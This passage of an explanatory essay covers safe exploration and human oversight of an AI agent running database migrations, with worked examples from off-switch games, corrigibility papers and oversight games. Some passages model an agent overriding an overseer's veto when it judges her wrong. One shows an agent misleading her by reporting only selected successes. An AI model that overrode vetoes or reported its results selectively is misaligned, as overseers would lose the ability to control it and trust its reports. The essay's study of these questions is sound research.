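| Copy of the real data | Failures caused by the data | Live customers and other systems |
| Live run with a snapshot | Nearly everything | Damage that also reaches the snapshot, or that people notice after deleting it |

A computer can run hundreds of rehearsals on a copy overnight, but they bring in no money. Live runs with a snapshot are slower, though each success is worth something in itself. A sensible plan uses the copy for the causes it can reproduce and saves the live runs for the rest.

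The team can check a copy by replaying failures that it already understands. If the old method failed ten times in live use and seven of those failures recur on the copy, the copy reproduces about 70% of such failures. With only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The new method may also fail in different ways from the old one, so this check doesn't prove that the new method's results on the copy will carry over to live use. The evidence also goes out of date if the vendor replaces the model behind the agent, because the earlier runs tested a system that nobody uses any more.

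### Expanding outwards from a known safe option

A sensible engineer first tries the migrations that most resemble past successes. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this habit into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which searches for the best option while keeping the result of every trial above a chosen threshold with high probability.

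Suppose the result that matters is how many minutes remain in the night's maintenance window when a migration finishes, and the overseer insists on at least 10. SafeOpt would proceed like this:

1. **Start from a known safe option.** The overseer names at least one. Here it is a table of 10 million rows, which leaves about 60 minutes.
2. **Calculate confidence bounds.** From the results so far, the algorithm works out a plausible range for each option. After several runs, the range for the 10-million-row table is 55 to 65 minutes.
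3. **Assume smoothness.** Somebody states how fast the result can change between similar options. Say that each extra million rows costs at most 2 minutes.
4. **Certify new options.** An option d million rows away counts as safe if 55 − 2d is at least 10. That covers every table up to 32.5 million rows.
5. **Test and expand.** The algorithm considers the certified options that might be the best one, and those that might let it certify more. It tries whichever of these it is least certain about. If a run at 32 million rows shows at least 40 minutes to spare, it can certify tables up to 47 million.

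At 47 million rows the lower bound might be 20 minutes, which would extend the limit to 52 million rows. If the lower bound there is exactly 10 minutes, expansion stops.

The last step sometimes means testing an option that is not itself promising. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that used the same safety check but always picked the most promising option certified as safe. In simulations, the variant sometimes got stuck because it did not test mediocre options at the edge of the safe region, which would have shown that better options were safe. An agent that proposes only the most promising trials could get stuck in the same way.

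Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Its choices very rarely fell below the threshold in either case. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while the fourth suggestion from an algorithm without the safety check scored below it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to flying robots, starting from controller settings already known to be safe.

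SafeOpt cannot reach a safe region that is cut off from its starting point. Suppose the migration tool spreads very large tables over more and more machines, so that tables of 55 to 75 million rows take too long but a table of 100 million finishes with 50 minutes to spare. SafeOpt stops at 52 million and never tests the larger table. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this limit and compare their algorithm only with the best option it could have reached safely. An overseer who falsely believes that all very large tables are dangerous would therefore still believe it after a perfectly run SafeOpt trial. The remedy is a second starting point, such as another company's record of migrating 100 million rows.

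A cautious enough smoothness assumption can also block trials without an explicit veto. If the overseer allows for a change of 4 minutes per million rows instead of 2, the first step reaches only 21 million rows. If she says that performance could collapse at any size, the rule in step 4 certifies nothing beyond the starting point. If her figure is too low, SafeOpt may certify a dangerous table. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises such methods for depending on this extra setting. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that can rely on the confidence bounds alone, but those bounds come from a statistical model with its own smoothness assumption.

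### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt assumes that one test doesn't affect the next. A migration can break that assumption by leaving the database in a state from which the team cannot restore it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require that an exploring agent can always get home. If somebody recalls it at an unplanned moment, then

probability of returning to the starting state ≥ δ,

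where δ is a safety level that the user chooses. They compare this to a novice with a model helicopter, who keeps it so low at first that it would land safely if the motor stopped.

The return plan has to work even though the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely maps. Each map has a safe route home, but the routes differ. An agent that sets out knows that a safe route exists, but it may pick the wrong one. Similarly, a migration isn't reversible just because the team is sure it can recover the data somehow. The team should restore a snapshot on a spare machine before the first trial.

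They tested their method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. Without a return requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty about the terrain removed |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Even the strictest of these requirements more than doubled what the rover learned, because a rover that gets stuck stops learning. Requiring a guaranteed return made exploration impossible. Requiring a 98% chance of return, calculated from the average map, did as badly as no requirement, because an average of several possible maps can include a route that some of them lack.

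Finding the best plan under this requirement can take an impractical amount of computation, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's gradual expansion, so a rover exploring unknown terrain enters a place only if there is good reason to think the place is safe and the rover can leave it again.

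### Paying for exploration out of earlier gains

Some overseers care less about any single run than about the year's total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its present revenue at any time. Their rule is

total value after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t,

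where μ₀ is the average value of the established method per round and α is the share that the company is willing to risk. The difference between the two sides is the budget for exploration.

Suppose a migration by the old method is worth 10 units and α is 10%, so the floor rises by 9 units a month. A successful migration by the new method is worth 11. A failed one is worth 8 with a snapshot and −10 without. A cautious start could go like this:

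| Month | Action | Value | Total | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old method | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | New method with snapshot, succeeds | 11 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | New method with snapshot, fails | 8 | 29 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | New method with snapshot, succeeds | 11 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The agent has to use the old method in the first month, because a failure then would leave the total at 8, below the floor of 9. A failed run without a snapshot lowers the budget by 19 units, which is more than the budget can cover yet. Eight more successes would bring the budget to 20 by month 12. With the old method alone, the company would need 19 months to accumulate 19 units.

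However, a run isn't worthwhile just because the budget would cover a failure. By month 12, the overseer's tally would be 19 successes and 2 failures, so the largest loss she should accept is 9.5 units. She should still refuse to drop the snapshot, because a failure without it would lose more than that, even though the budget would cover the loss.

Wu and colleagues compare two ways to manage the budget. BudgetFirst uses the established method until it has saved enough to cover all the losses that learning might cause. Conservative UCB checks before each round whether the most promising option could push the total below the floor, and if so uses the established method instead. In their test, the established method was worth 0.5 per round, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α at 10%, the floor was 0.45 per round, so each round of the established method added 0.05 to the budget.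 An untried option might be worth nothing, which would use up 0.45, so it takes nine rounds of the established method to save enough for one attempt. Over a long run, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as the same algorithm without a floor.

BudgetFirst provably multiplies the usual amount of reward lost while learning by a factor that grows as α shrinks, while Conservative UCB only adds an amount that grows slowly with the number of rounds. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) presents an algorithm that removes even that growth, and a variant that considers the variability of results as well as their average. So an overseer who wants a floor on performance should not make the agent build up a surplus for years before its first trial.

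A floor on the total still works poorly for some harms. After enough good months, the budget would allow a very large loss in a single run. The customers whose records the agent loses may also not be the ones whose smooth migrations built up the budget.

### Making every step acceptable to the person it affects

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) instead asks for a guarantee to each person. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use everything they know to act in the client's interest. Applied strictly, this duty allows only the greedy rule. The paper relaxes it slightly by letting the system choose by lottery, provided that the lottery's expected value is at least that of the person's default option.

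In their example, three options are worth a whole number between 0 and 30, 0 and 20, and 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Their averages are 15, 10 and 5, so the first option is the default. One use reveals an option's value for good. The system gives the first person the default, and what happens next depends on the result:

- If the default is worth 5 or less, the system can try either of the others.
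- If it is worth 8, the system can try the second option, or a lottery that gives the third at most a 40% chance. The average is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.
- If it is worth more than 10, the system can never try anything else.

The last case has a probability of 20 in 31, or about 65%. If the default is worth 11, the second option still has a 43% chance of being better, but nobody will ever find out. A good fallback blocks learning here just as the reliable old migration method does. In the worst cases that Bahar and colleagues construct, the guarantee deprives people of most of the value they could have had. In a milder case, where the options have similar ranges, the best possible result without the guarantee is at most 8/7 of the best possible with it.

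Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, work out the best lotteries when a safe option worth 0 is always available. Suppose a good option has an expected value of g and a risky one of −r. The highest chance that the system can give the risky option is

g / (g + r).

In the migration case, the run with a snapshot is worth +0.7 to the overseer and the run without one is worth −1.1. A lottery between them could therefore assign a 39% chance (0.7/1.8) to the run without a snapshot and still have an expected value of zero. She would be foolish to accept it, because on her beliefs it carries a 3.9% chance of losing 20 units, and she would learn nearly as much from the run with a snapshot. Lotteries make sense when no milder version of the risky option exists.

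When lotteries are needed, the order of trials matters. Another example in the 2020 paper has four unknown options with expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A system that tries the first two by themselves may find that both are worth less than zero. It then has no option good enough to offset the expected losses from the other two, so it must use the safe option forever. The system does better if it starts with a lottery that gives the first option a 1/3 chance and the third a 2/3 chance. Once any option proves to be worth more than zero, the system can keep mixing it with untried ones until it has tried them all.

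Exploration therefore becomes impossible when the overseer expects none of the remaining options to beat the fallback. If she also demands that every option in a lottery be acceptable by itself, the risky ones are ruled out immediately. Both papers assume that a single use reveals an option's value. This makes exploration look much easier than it is for a migration, where one success lowers the overseer's estimate only from 10% to 9.1%. The guarantee also applies to average outcomes. Bahar and colleagues note that one could weigh bad outcomes more heavily, and an overseer responsible for other people's records probably should.

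### Setting how cautious the agent is

Recent work tries to let the overseer state a tolerable failure rate and have an algorithm calculate how cautious the agent must be. Much of it uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold that a new case of the same kind will cross with at most a chosen probability. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot that sweeps objects across a surface while a filter blocks risky movements. Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 made the filter intervene earlier and keep the objects further from a forbidden area.

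*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with data from a policy that the user already considers safe. The method limits how many times more likely the agent can be to take any given action than that established policy. If the established policy uses the new migration method in 2% of months, a limit of 5 would let the agent use it in up to roughly 10%. The algorithm picks the loosest limit that the data support for the stated tolerance. On a molecular design task, a moderate limit even improved performance, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

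Prinster and colleagues also explain why it is a mistake to test several candidates and simply take the boldest that looks safe. Suppose ten migration methods each fail 5% of the time, and the company tries each one 50 times. There is a 55% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and the company would pick it despite its 5% failure rate. Their method corrects for this selection, but it can't help an overseer who has vetoed every run. Any multiple of a zero chance is zero, so somebody has to approve a first trial before there is anything to calibrate.

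Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust caution during use. Several weaker AI models rate each action that an agent proposes, and the agent loses points for actions that they rate very differently from a safe default. A number λ sets how heavily those ratings count. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the tolerated loss rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel one loss.

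Taking the safe default also counts as a clean step. If the agent becomes so cautious that it always falls back on the default, λ drifts down until the agent tries something else, so every refusal eventually ends, even one that produces no evidence. However, the agent may keep relaxing until it causes failures at about the tolerated rate.

That happened in Overman and Bayati's tests. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming tasks, and the most thorough solution had a 50% chance of containing a deliberately planted weakness. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a weakness and 29% solved the task. With a 5% tolerance, 5% contained a weakness and 14.3% solved the task. Always choosing the least ambitious solution eliminated the weaknesses, but only 12% solved the task, so strict caution removed most of the benefit. The result was better in a text adventure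 game with moral choices, where a 15% tolerance cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and the score stayed about the same. Overman and Bayati warn that the method requires observed losses and does not suit very rare catastrophes.

Two equally safe filters can differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filters for a simulated ball moving through a maze with an obstacle. All three let through about 2% of dangerous actions, but one refused 16% of safe actions while the other two refused 30% and 32%. The two stricter filters worked from a summary of the camera image that left out nearly all information about the obstacle, so they could not tell a safe push from a dangerous one and had to refuse both. The ball reached 72% of its reachable goals with the least strict filter,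 as many as with no filter, and 39% and 32% with the other two.

Human overseers may refuse too much for the same reason. A reviewer who sees only "migrate table: approve or deny?" can't tell whether the table is busy. Showing her the table's size and current traffic might reduce her refusals without making her less careful.

However, a filter can meet the overall limit and still miss many actions that are dangerous for one particular reason. One of the two stricter filters let through 1.8% of all dangerous actions but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the obstacle. The 2% limit also applies only to actions like those in the calibration data, which were random. An AI agent's proposals are never random, and Mootz and colleagues leave actions chosen by a planner for future work. Calibration also requires recorded dangerous cases, at least 49 for a 2% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit,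 and an overseer who vetoes everything will not have them.

### What each method asks of the overseer

| Method | What she has to supply | What she gets | When exploration can stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a snapshot | A risk estimate and a view on carry-over | A gain on average, by her own beliefs | Failures lower her acceptable loss below the trial's |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting option, a threshold and a smoothness limit | A high probability that no test falls below the threshold | The remaining options are cut off |
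| Return requirement | A starting state and a required chance of return | A return plan known in advance | No new step has a good enough way back |
| Conservative bandit | The old method's value and the share she would risk | A floor under the running total | The share is zero, so the old method adds nothing to the budget |
| Fiduciary or Bayesian safety | An expected value for every option | An expected result for each person at least as good as the fallback | Nothing left looks better than the fallback |
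| Calibrated caution | A tolerated failure rate and observed outcomes | A limit on the average failure rate | With a limit on policy change, when the safe policy never takes the action |

Overseers who dislike estimating probabilities will find the return requirement easiest to discuss, because they can ask to see a restored database. Bayesian safety will be hardest for them, because it requires an expected value for options that nobody has tried. For the migration, the team can combine the simplest parts: a tested restore, a snapshot before each run, small tables first, and stakes that rise with her tally. A floor on the yearly total is also useful if the company's finances are tight.

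### How trials go wrong

Even a trial that everyone agreed to can end without settling anything. A short plan written before the first run helps prevent the following failures.

- **The trial is too mild to inform.** If the new method really fails 1% of the time, twelve clean runs are about three times as likely as they would be at 10%. On tiny tables, the two rates might shrink to 0.01% and 0.1%, and twelve clean runs would then be almost equally likely either way. The sign is that the overseer expects the trial to succeed even if her fear is correct. She should say beforehand what result would change her mind.
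- **Somebody changes the stopping rule midway.** A team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get twelve clean runs in a row from any method that sometimes works. A method that fails 10% of the time needs only about 25 runs on average to do it. The opposite abuse is an overseer who sees twelve clean runs and asks for twelve more without giving a new reason. Every run should count towards the tally, including the failed ones.
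- **One failure ends all testing.** Even a good method can fail during the trial, so the plan should say what happens then. If the first run fails, the overseer needs 32 clean runs afterwards instead of twelve, but the trial with a snapshot is still worth +0.45 units per run on her beliefs. She should pause to find the cause and then continue, unless the failure cost more than the trial was supposed to allow.
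- **The method changes during the trial.** Engineers often fix a fault after a failure, which is sensible, but the earlier clean runs then describe a slightly different method. The sign is a tally that combines several versions. The overseer can count the old runs at a discount, or in full if the fix clearly affects nothing else.
- **The trial never reaches a decision.** If the stakes have stayed the same for a year despite clean results, somebody should compare them with the limit that her tally now supports.

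## Obeying the veto and informing the overseer

An overseer can refuse the trial as well as the migration, even when the trial is worth +0.7 units by her own figures. Suppose the agent has tested the new method on copies of the database, estimates that the method fails 1% of the time, and believes she is wrong. The agent then has to decide whether to obey her anyway and what to tell her.

### When uncertainty gives an agent a reason to wait

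Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

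where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. If she always decides correctly, this is never negative, because she stops only the actions that would have harmed her. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the migration agent thinks a failure would be equally likely to lose the overseer 20 units or 200, so a run is worth either 0.79 or −1.01. Running the migration immediately is worth −0.11 on average. An overseer who knew the true failure rate and never made mistakes would allow the run only if it were worth 0.79, so waiting for her would be worth about 0.40 on average.

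The real overseer may not know the failure rate. In the earlier choice model, she approves 25% of the time if her fear is false and the harm is 20, and 27% of the time if she knows the facts and the harm is 200. So she is slightly more likely to approve when the run is worth less to her. Waiting is now worth about −0.04, so the agent would do better to withdraw the proposal. If the agent is more than about 56% sure that her fear is false, running the migration without waiting is the best option in the model.

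Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot whose uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve, waiting for a person's approval can be best only if the person tends to allow the action more often as its value rises. A person with a false fear may not do this. They also show that a robot certain of the action's value should wait only for a perfectly rational person. For example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

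Later analyses agree. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A designer can't solve this by making the agent permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had many options. Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about the action's value. The migration agent has test results too, and its reason for waiting weakens as they accumulate.

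### What strict obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot follows every order. The other estimates her preferences from all her orders and does whatever is best on that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the estimating robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is always right. As the estimating robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only correct orders.

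By this argument, the company loses 79 units by obeying a mistaken veto a hundred times. But the argument assumes the learner's model is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some of the features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the best possible performance.

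The migration agent could easily make the first of these errors. Suppose the new method copies customers' addresses to an outside server, and the overseer counts this as a loss of 3 units per run. If the agent's model includes only successes and failures, the agent values a run at +0.79 when it is worth −2.21 to her. The agent would then mistake her objection for a false fear.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is right. If it is, a robot that fits its estimate to a single order should nearly always agree with that order. The robot can therefore obey at first and count how often it would have agreed. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, a check based on ten orders helped when features were missing from the model and did no harm otherwise.

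The check would not catch every error. A learner that assumes the overseer knows the true risk can explain her veto by inferring a harm of 209 units, so it passes the check even though its assumption is false. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

Even an accurate learner is much less reliable when it disagrees with a competent overseer. Suppose the learner judges 95% of proposals correctly and the overseer 90%, and their errors are independent. Only the learner is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the overseer is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. So the learner is wrong in 32% of their disagreements, compared with 5% of all cases.

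If the learner overrode her every time they disagreed, it would gain 0.79 units in 68% of cases. The company would gain overall only if it lost less than about 1.7 units on average in the other 32%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 13%. The learner can't easily judge whether the losses are that small, because it has misjudged the risk in these cases.

### Why a veto should bind whatever the learner believes

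Researchers who study corrigibility want obedience that does not depend on the agent's judgement. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a system corrigible if it goes along with any intervention that its creators consider, rightly or wrongly, a correction, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist.

Carey (2017) gives a reason for this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A system that learns what people value has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction as long as the instruction gives it information about what they value. Carey constructs cases in which an error in the system's reward model removes this incentive, so the system stops obeying when people most need to correct it. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works. For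 the migration, that module could be a permission check that blocks the command unless the overseer approves it, whatever the agent thinks of her reasons.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study when such guarantees hold. One of their proofs shows that a preference learner will shut down properly, but it assumes, among other things, that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. Mistaken vetoes violate that assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the learner will obey them.

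*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks an agent's goals. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The goals' weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. An agent built this way obeys the migration veto even if it expects to forgo 79 units by doing so instead of 0.79.

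Nayebi also proves that an obedient agent can do harm on balance and a disobedient one can do good. The proof guarantees that obedience does no harm on average under two added conditions: the overseer stops any action that is worse in expectation than stopping, and stopping is itself harmless. An overseer who wrongly vetoes a good migration loses a benefit but still meets the first condition, whereas one who wrongly approves a dangerous migration violates it.

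The second condition depends on when the overseer vetoes the migration. A veto before it starts leaves a working database, but one halfway through may leave the records split between two formats. The agent should therefore tell her beforehand when it can safely stop.

A veto is also binding only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should yield to its owner in the snow but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The agent can check who gave the order without judging whether it is wise.

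The table compares three policies for the migration, depending on who is mistaken. The assumptions are that a snapshot limits the loss from a failed trial run to 2 units and that taking one adds no loss.

| What the agent does | Overseer mistaken (true failure rate 1%) | Agent mistaken (true failure rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the migration despite the veto | +0.79 per run | −1.1 per run |
| Obeys and says nothing | 0 | 0 |
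| Obeys, and persuades her to allow a trial | +0.97 per run | +0.7 per run |

A trial does best in both columns, but the agent still needs the overseer's permission to run it, because the agent might be wrong about the snapshot too, or she might object to something that restoring a snapshot can't undo.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

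| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for the overseer's decision but tells her nothing about the code, her best policy is to allow it only on version 2.0, which earns 1 unit on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the version 1.0 code immediately and waits only with the other code. So even when the overseer is perfectly rational, always waiting can lower the average payoff.

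But if the agent tells her which code it has, she can allow only the matching combinations. This earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2 units, and the agent can wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. Partial communication doesn't always help, and can even make it optimal for the agent to defer less.

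The overseer knows how much a failure would matter, so if the migration agent reports all its test results, this argument for letting the agent decide no longer applies. But Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no downside and that the person reasons perfectly.

#### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a penalty for asking and extends the interaction over many steps. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" and the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee", without either seeing the other's choice first.

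| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human can replace or stop the action |

The human can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical, so safety depends on whether the agent chooses to ask.

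Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. This requires two assumptions. The game must have a potential, meaning a single shared quantity that changes by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. And apart from that quantity, the human must not benefit from being asked. A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward. In one experiment, both players received a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing, and a small penalty per step.

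In that experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava. The simulated human could recognise danger but corrected the agent only by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening about 28% of the time. In another experiment, language models played both roles in office and household tasks. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for future work.

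The game offers little protection against a false fear, because its shared reward assumes that the list of unsafe actions is correct. If the overseer wrongly fears the new migration method and puts it on that list, the agent learns to ask every time and she learns to stop it every time. Their reward then reflects perfect safety and a small penalty, with no deduction for the 0.79 units they give up.

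A separate theorem limits the loss in task performance. If each correction reduces performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With ε = 0.79 and a discount of 1.5% per proposal (γ = 0.985), the limit is about 53 units, the entire value of the new method.

Overman and Bayati also allow the players' valuations to differ by up to δ. Their result then guarantees that if the agent prefers playing by more than 2δ, the human prefers it too. In the migration case, the two valuations of a run differ by 1.89 units (0.79 against −1.1), so the agent would have to gain more than 3.78. A run never gains more than 1, so the guarantee never applies.

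#### Tong's model and the cost of an unconvincing message

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four moves but gives each side private information. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent knows whether its proposal is sound. Both want the same total reward. In the simplest version, each side is one of two types, and overseeing means either accepting the proposal or stopping it for that round.

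Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf quickly. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is failing. The robot's sensors show a failing bracket, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. To her, the grab is worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49,

so she lets it go ahead. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

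Asking lowers the payoff by 100 units. If the operator doesn't treat a question from the robot as a sign of danger, asking changes nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and the shelf collapses. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the grab when it asks. The robot is unsure whether she would mind the accident, and asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance that she would is above 100/840, or about 12%. At 50%, the shared understanding adds an average of 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96 units per proposal.

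The same reasoning applies to the migration overseer, although she trusts too little and the warehouse operator trusts too much. Suppose her 10% estimate of failure comes from thinking it equally likely that the method is sound and fails 1% of the time, or is faulty and fails 19% of the time. A run is then worth 0.79 if the method is sound and −2.99 if it is faulty, which again averages −1.1. She will approve once she puts the chance of a fault below 0.79/3.78, or 21%.

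If the agent would call a method sound whatever it had found, its message shouldn't change the overseer's mind. If it calls every sound method sound, but also some faulty ones, she should approve only if it does this for fewer than 26% of faulty methods. She can test this on a copy of the database by giving the agent methods with known faults. If it flags ten out of ten, she can be 95% confident that it would call fewer than 26% of faulty methods sound, at least for faults of that kind.

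Without a convincing message, the warehouse operator still sees the accidents and gradually learns to intervene. Tong bounds the average number of outcomes this takes by dividing the change needed in the operator's log odds by the information each outcome carries. The same calculation for the migration gives between 8 and 9 runs to correct the overseer's fear. But a stopped round in Tong's model produces no outcome, so an overseer who vetoes every run stays at 50%.

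Tong also considers an operator who takes a warning into account only from the next round. The robot then incurs a loss from its first question, which the operator ignores, but its later questions work. Similarly, an agent may have to make honest reports for some time before an overseer acts on them.

### Whether information frees people from false fears

Two research groups have tested whether people abandon a false fear after seeing someone else act differently. Both used versions of the bee game, in which players often avoid every bee with one feature even though only bees with a combination of two features are dangerous.

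*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 174 adults first learned alone to tell friendly bees from dangerous ones. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee gave no feedback. About a third of the participants learned the right rule, and another third fell into the trap. Everyone then watched a virtual player make 32 choices, without seeing the results, and played again.

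Nearly 40% of the trapped players who watched someone follow the right rule then used it themselves. Of those who watched someone follow the same wrong rule they already held, 93% stayed with it. In a second experiment, with 150 adults, trapped players watched someone follow a different wrong rule, and about 30% still found the right one. The different rule led them to try bees they had been avoiding, and they learned the right rule from the results.

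Players who already knew the right rule kept it after watching someone follow a wrong one. Hayes and colleagues conclude that people generally work out what the other person believes and compare it with their own experience, rather than just copying what they see. Players who had not settled on a rule were more easily led, and in the first experiment 48% of those who watched a wrong rule adopted it. An overseer with no firm view may therefore pick up an agent's mistakes as readily as its knowledge.

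Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, found a weaker effect. After each of their own choices, players saw their partner's choice, but again not its result. When real people played in pairs, only one of the seven trapped players whose partner knew the right rule escaped. The researchers then replaced the partners with programs. A third of the trapped players who watched a program use the right rule escaped, compared with fewer than 10% of those who watched one use a different wrong rule and none of those who kept playing alone.

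In a third experiment, players also read a description of the partner's rule, such as "avoid bees with both antennae and dots". Now 80% of the trapped players with a well-informed partner escaped, as did over 30% of those whose partner had a different wrong rule. But more than 15% of the trapped players whose partner had a different wrong rule swapped their own rule for the partner's.

The description matters because a list of choices is hard to use. There were 16 kinds of bee, and few people can remember what a partner did with each. Someone who works out the rule needs to remember only two features, and can see which of her own refusals it contradicts. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which most trapped players stayed trapped even after watching a partner follow the best rule. It identifies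 working out the rule as a key bottleneck.

This may also explain why Hayes and colleagues found a larger effect. They suggest that watching an uninterrupted block of choices made the rule easier to spot. Their study also used only eight kinds of bee.

An agent that wants to correct an overseer's fear should therefore state the rule behind other people's approvals. For example, it could tell her that another team refuses the new method only when a table has over 40 million rows and customers are using it. She can then see that her own rule of refusing all large tables also blocks the overnight jobs. She would learn less from hearing that the team approved 31 of its last 40 migrations.

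A description alone may still not be enough, because an overseer who tests a new rule risks far more than the players did. Budiono and colleagues also suggest that trapped players ignored partners who avoided bees the players knew to be safe, because those partners seemed incompetent. An overseer may likewise ignore an agent that raises false alarms about jobs she understands. Hayes and colleagues leave open whether people learn as much from an algorithm as from another person.

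### Informing without manipulating

An agent can mislead an overseer without telling her anything false. Suppose it has run 40 tests of the new method, with 35 successes and 5 failures, and shows her only 12 of the successes. She adds them to her initial tally of 9 successes and 1 failure and estimates a failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. That is below the break-even risk of 4.8%, so she approves. With the full record, she would have estimated 6/50, or 12%, and at that rate each run loses 1.52 units on average.

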